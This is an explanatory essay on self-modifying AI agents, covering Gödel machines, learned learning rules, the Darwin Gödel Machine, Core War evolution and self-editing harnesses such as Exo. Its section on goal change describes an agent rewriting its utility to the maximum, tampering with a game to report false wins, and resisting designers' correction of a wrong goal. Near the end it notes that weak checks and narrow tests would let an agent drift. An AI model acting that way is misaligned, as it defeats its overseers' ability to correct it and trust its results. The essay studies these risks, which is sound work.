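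The difficulty is finding the proofs. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. For a game-playing bot, though, a bigger obstacle is probably the need for axioms about the environment. A chess bot might prove that a faster routine for listing legal moves gives the same list as the old one. But to prove that valuing bishops at 3.2 would win more games against people, it would need axioms about how people play chess, and nobody has any that are precise enough. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives a similar example from programming, where an extra testing tool sounds useful for a program that writes code but might only confuse it.

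The search can also take impractically long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-generating programs less time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. Even if that program needed just one step, the searcher might take $10^{20}$ steps to reach it, which is more than 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber can still call the searcher optimal in a mathematical sense, because this slowdown factor stays the same as problems get harder.

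Schmidhuber argues that the limits of proof shouldn't worry us, since humans can't do much either if no proof exists. That seems wrong, because a programmer can try the new bishop value in thousands of games and keep it if the bot wins more often, without proving anything.

### When an agent would change its own goal

A Gödel machine can rewrite its goal only if it proves that doing so is useful by its present goal. Other agents might change their goals without such a proof. Everitt and colleagues imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the text interface also lets it type a command that changes its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, so that every outcome gets the top score of 1. Whether the agent would type the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

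Suppose that ordinary play gives the agent an average utility of 0.5 per step and that its discount factor is 0.9. The total is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. With the new utility function, it would get 1 per step and a total of 10, but it would no longer have any reason to play well. By the original function, its careless play might be worth only 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

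| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it would have afterwards | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play the same way as before | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking into account that it will play differently | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because it would win fewer games if it no longer aimed to win.

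*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already argued that an agent which looks ahead in this way will not choose to change its utility function. Its proof showed that at least one optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. Everitt and colleagues later proved that this holds for every optimal policy of a realistic agent. Their proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do.

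A realistic agent is not necessarily safe. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct that goal, for the same reason it wouldn't type the command. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its goal alone but tampers with the chess program so that the program reports a win after every move.

Most existing bots can't change their own goals, however they evaluate the future. A Q-learning bot, for example, has no action that edits its reward function.

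### Learning rules discovered by computer

Researchers have had more practical success with the learning rule. According to Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, people found the usual rules by hand over years of research. In a paper in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had a computer discover one:

1. A neural network called the meta-network takes the place of the learning rule. Its parameters are random at first, so it teaches nothing useful.
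2. Many agents play, each in its own game. The meta-network receives their actions, rewards and predictions, and gives each agent targets for how likely its actions should be and what it should predict.
3. Each agent adjusts its parameters towards the targets.
4. The program calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have led the agents to earn more reward, and makes them.

The designers left the meaning of some predictions open, and by the end some of these had come to anticipate events such as large rewards.

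The team trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. It then added harder environments, for a total of 103, and trained another rule, Disco103. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version and that Disco103 used 2,048 processor cores for 60 hours. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) summarises the result as a rule that can match or surpass human-designed ones on Atari, on a set of games called Procgen, and on *Crafter*, a survival game. Only *Crafter* tests whether Disco103 transfers to games outside its training, because its training included the other two.

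Gaspard tested Disco103 on six tasks against DQN, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. After 4 million steps, Disco103 had the higher average score on *Q\*bert* (874 against 409) and *Seaquest* (441 against 389), but DQN did better on the other four, including *Breakout* (9.2 against 1.6). Gaspard used small networks that read the game's memory, whereas the original agents had large networks, took the screen as input and trained for much longer, so the comparison doesn't contradict the original results. But it suggests the discovered rule isn't the best choice in every setting.

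Gaspard also tried to discover a rule using 16 games generated by random neural networks instead of human-designed games. Agents learned better with the resulting rule than with its untrained version in all 26 games tested, but the rule performed worse than DQN on all six human-designed tasks.

In these experiments, no agent changed its own learning rule. A separate program adjusted the rule while the agents played, and the researchers then froze it and used it to train new agents.

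### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a program that does change its own code, using tests where Schmidhuber's design requires proofs. It starts as a simple coding agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. If the copy can still edit code, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

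The system is more likely to pick agents that score well and have few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive. This matters because one change may make an agent worse before a later change makes it better. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

On SWE-bench, a set of tasks that require changes to existing Python projects, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full set, while the original agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the apparent gain on the 50 tasks was probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

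The new features included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. These features also helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not been used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

A control experiment tested whether self-modification mattered by having the original agent write all the changes. Performance improved early on and then levelled off, which suggests that the rewritten agents had become better at making changes. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

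Self-modification suits programming because coding tests measure the same skill an agent needs to change itself. A chess bot that gets better at chess doesn't get better at writing chess programs. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make self-modification work without this overlap in skills. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure determines what an agent should improve. Their version combines the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes in one program, and the agent can edit all of it. Agents made themselves better at improving by adding a lasting memory and a record of past scores. These additions still helped when the researchers moved the agents from reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots to grading solutions to maths problems. The researchers say their results don't yet show unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

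Other researchers have changed how the system chooses which agents to develop. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine makes this choice using a measure based on an agent's whole branch of the family tree.

### Evolving programs for *Core War*

In *Core War*, a programming game from 1984, self-modification is part of normal play. Players write small programs called warriors that share a memory, usually of 8,000 cells. Each warrior tries to make the others crash, for example by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to execute one. The memory doesn't separate code from data, so warriors can overwrite their own instructions as well as their opponents', and often do.

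In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and modify warriors. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor finishes with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. The system keeps changes that score well, but also keeps warriors that behave differently from one another, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

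A warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. The researchers then evolved a separate warrior against each of the 294. Of the human-written warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or draw with only 27.9% of them, so most were specialized against a single opponent.

The team dealt with this by evolving warriors in rounds, testing each new one against all the earlier winners. Over the rounds, the warriors got better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat about 80% of them. There were also 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) when warriors faced many past winners than when they faced only the latest one.

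A warrior that rewrites itself during a battle doesn't keep the changes for the next one. The lasting improvements came from the language model and the scoring, not from the warriors' changes to themselves.

### Changing the harness during play

By 2026, several systems could revise a model's harness without changing the model. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points out that designers must decide who proposes the changes and which code the changes may affect. *Self-Harness* (2026) takes a fairly cautious approach in which the model suggests limited edits to certain parts of its harness, and the system accepts an edit only if test results don't get worse. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets the agent edit all of the source code that runs it, including its instructions and tools.

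Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Harness* that Gemini completed *Pokémon Blue* and two other *Pokémon* games while people repeatedly improved its harness. They then automated the improvements. In a blog post of the same title, Karten explains that the automated version can store memories, write reusable skills, set up helper agents and revise its own prompt. Starting without memories or hand-made tools, it reached early and middle milestones in *Pokémon Red* and *Emerald*.

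*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could rewrite nearly all of its harness in the middle of a game. The researchers tested it in a world based on *RuneScape*, an online role-playing game, against two ordinary harnesses, Codex and Pi, that used the same OpenAI model. One task was to raise every combat skill to its maximum. Exo wrote a tool that handled many attacks at once, so the model no longer had to decide on each one. When attacks on some targets kept failing, it changed the tool to skip them. Later it wrote another tool that chose which skill to train and stopped when the character's health was low.

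Rewriting itself made Exo more expensive at first. After ten minutes, it had spent $0.31 on the model, compared with $0.12 for Codex and $0.16 for Pi. Pi overtook Exo in total spending after 25 minutes, and Codex overtook Exo after 86. By the end, Exo had spent $3.71, Codex $7.26 and Pi $7.95. All three completed the task, so in this case self-modification made the agent cheaper to run but didn't let it do anything the others couldn't.

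When the task was to complete as many quests as possible, Exo did worse. It cost $0.28 per quest point, compared with $0.24 for Codex and $0.21 for Pi. Every quest is different, so Exo had few chances to reuse its tools.

None of these systems trains a new version of its own language model. AI companies train the new versions, with growing help from AI. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of this help.

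### The argument from a fixed outer layer

In every one of these systems, people fixed something that the program could not change:

| System | What could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 and Disco103 | The learning rule | The search procedure, the games and the rewards |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the tests, the archive and the way of choosing agents from it |
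| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including the part that proposes changes | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the way of choosing agents |
| Digital Red Queen | The warriors | The language model, the scoring and the simulator |
| Continual Harness | Memories, skills, helper agents and the prompt | The language model and the code that calls it |
| Exo | Nearly all of the harness | The language model, the record of past events and the check on new versions |

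A sceptic could argue that no program ever exceeds its design, because whatever a program rewrites, it still runs on some outer layer that people designed and that it can't rewrite.

The sceptic is right that some layer always stays fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that adding a second program to improve the improver only moves the limit up a level, and that this could go on forever. They avoid this by letting one program edit all of itself, but that program still needs a computer that runs Python. Schmidhuber's machine can replace its own axioms, but it can't change how its hardware carries out instructions. The laws of physics would still limit a robot that rebuilt its own hardware.

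The sceptic is also right about the policy space. Let $c_t$ be everything the program can edit, $o_{t+1}$ the next input it receives, and $U$ the fixed layer. Then

$$c_{t+1} = U(c_t, o_{t+1})$$

The starting code and the inputs therefore determine every later version of the program, and any policy it comes to follow was in its policy space from the beginning. If the chess bot with a ceiling of 0.1 on its weight for legal moves had been able to raise that ceiling itself, it would have had the larger policy space from the start.

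A program's policy space also can't contain every possible policy. Everitt and colleagues show this for an agent that chooses, at every step, both a move and the name of the policy it will follow next. If the agent has ten names to choose from, a policy must specify what to do after each of the ten choices. With at least two possible moves each time, there are at least $2^{10}$, or 1,024, policies. Adding more names doesn't help, because the number of policies grows much faster than the number of names.

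But the policy space may still be large, depending on what the fixed layer prevents. A file of only 1,000 bytes can have about $10^{2408}$ different contents. Most of them aren't working programs, but a fixed layer that runs any working program rules out hardly any way of playing chess. Samuel's fixed list of 38 terms, by contrast, ruled out every concept that the terms couldn't express.

A fixed layer also doesn't limit a program to its designers' skill. Deep Blue could not change any of its code, yet it beat everyone who built it. In *Core War*, the language model, the scoring and the simulator stayed the same from round to round while the warriors got better.

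The designers also can't predict what the program will do just from knowing its fixed layer. Krentsel and colleagues ran Exo three times from the same starting code, on the same office and household tasks in the same order. Two runs produced tools that were useful for many tasks, while the third produced many tools for particular situations. The sceptic makes the same mistake as people who think a bot can't surprise its designer because its instructions determine its moves.

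Fixed parts can still limit skill in practice, but only experiments can show how much. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model limits what their system can do. When Krentsel and colleagues gave Exo a much weaker model, Exo made few changes to its harness and didn't reuse the tools it had built, so it cost about as much as a version that couldn't modify itself.

Whether a self-modifying agent keeps serving its designers' purpose depends on what the fixed layer checks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, each generation of agents could drift further from what people want while its scores go up. Exo can't erase its history, and it can't start using new code without the approval of a separate program called the guardian. But by default the guardian checks only that the new code builds, so it would approve a harmful version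 that does.
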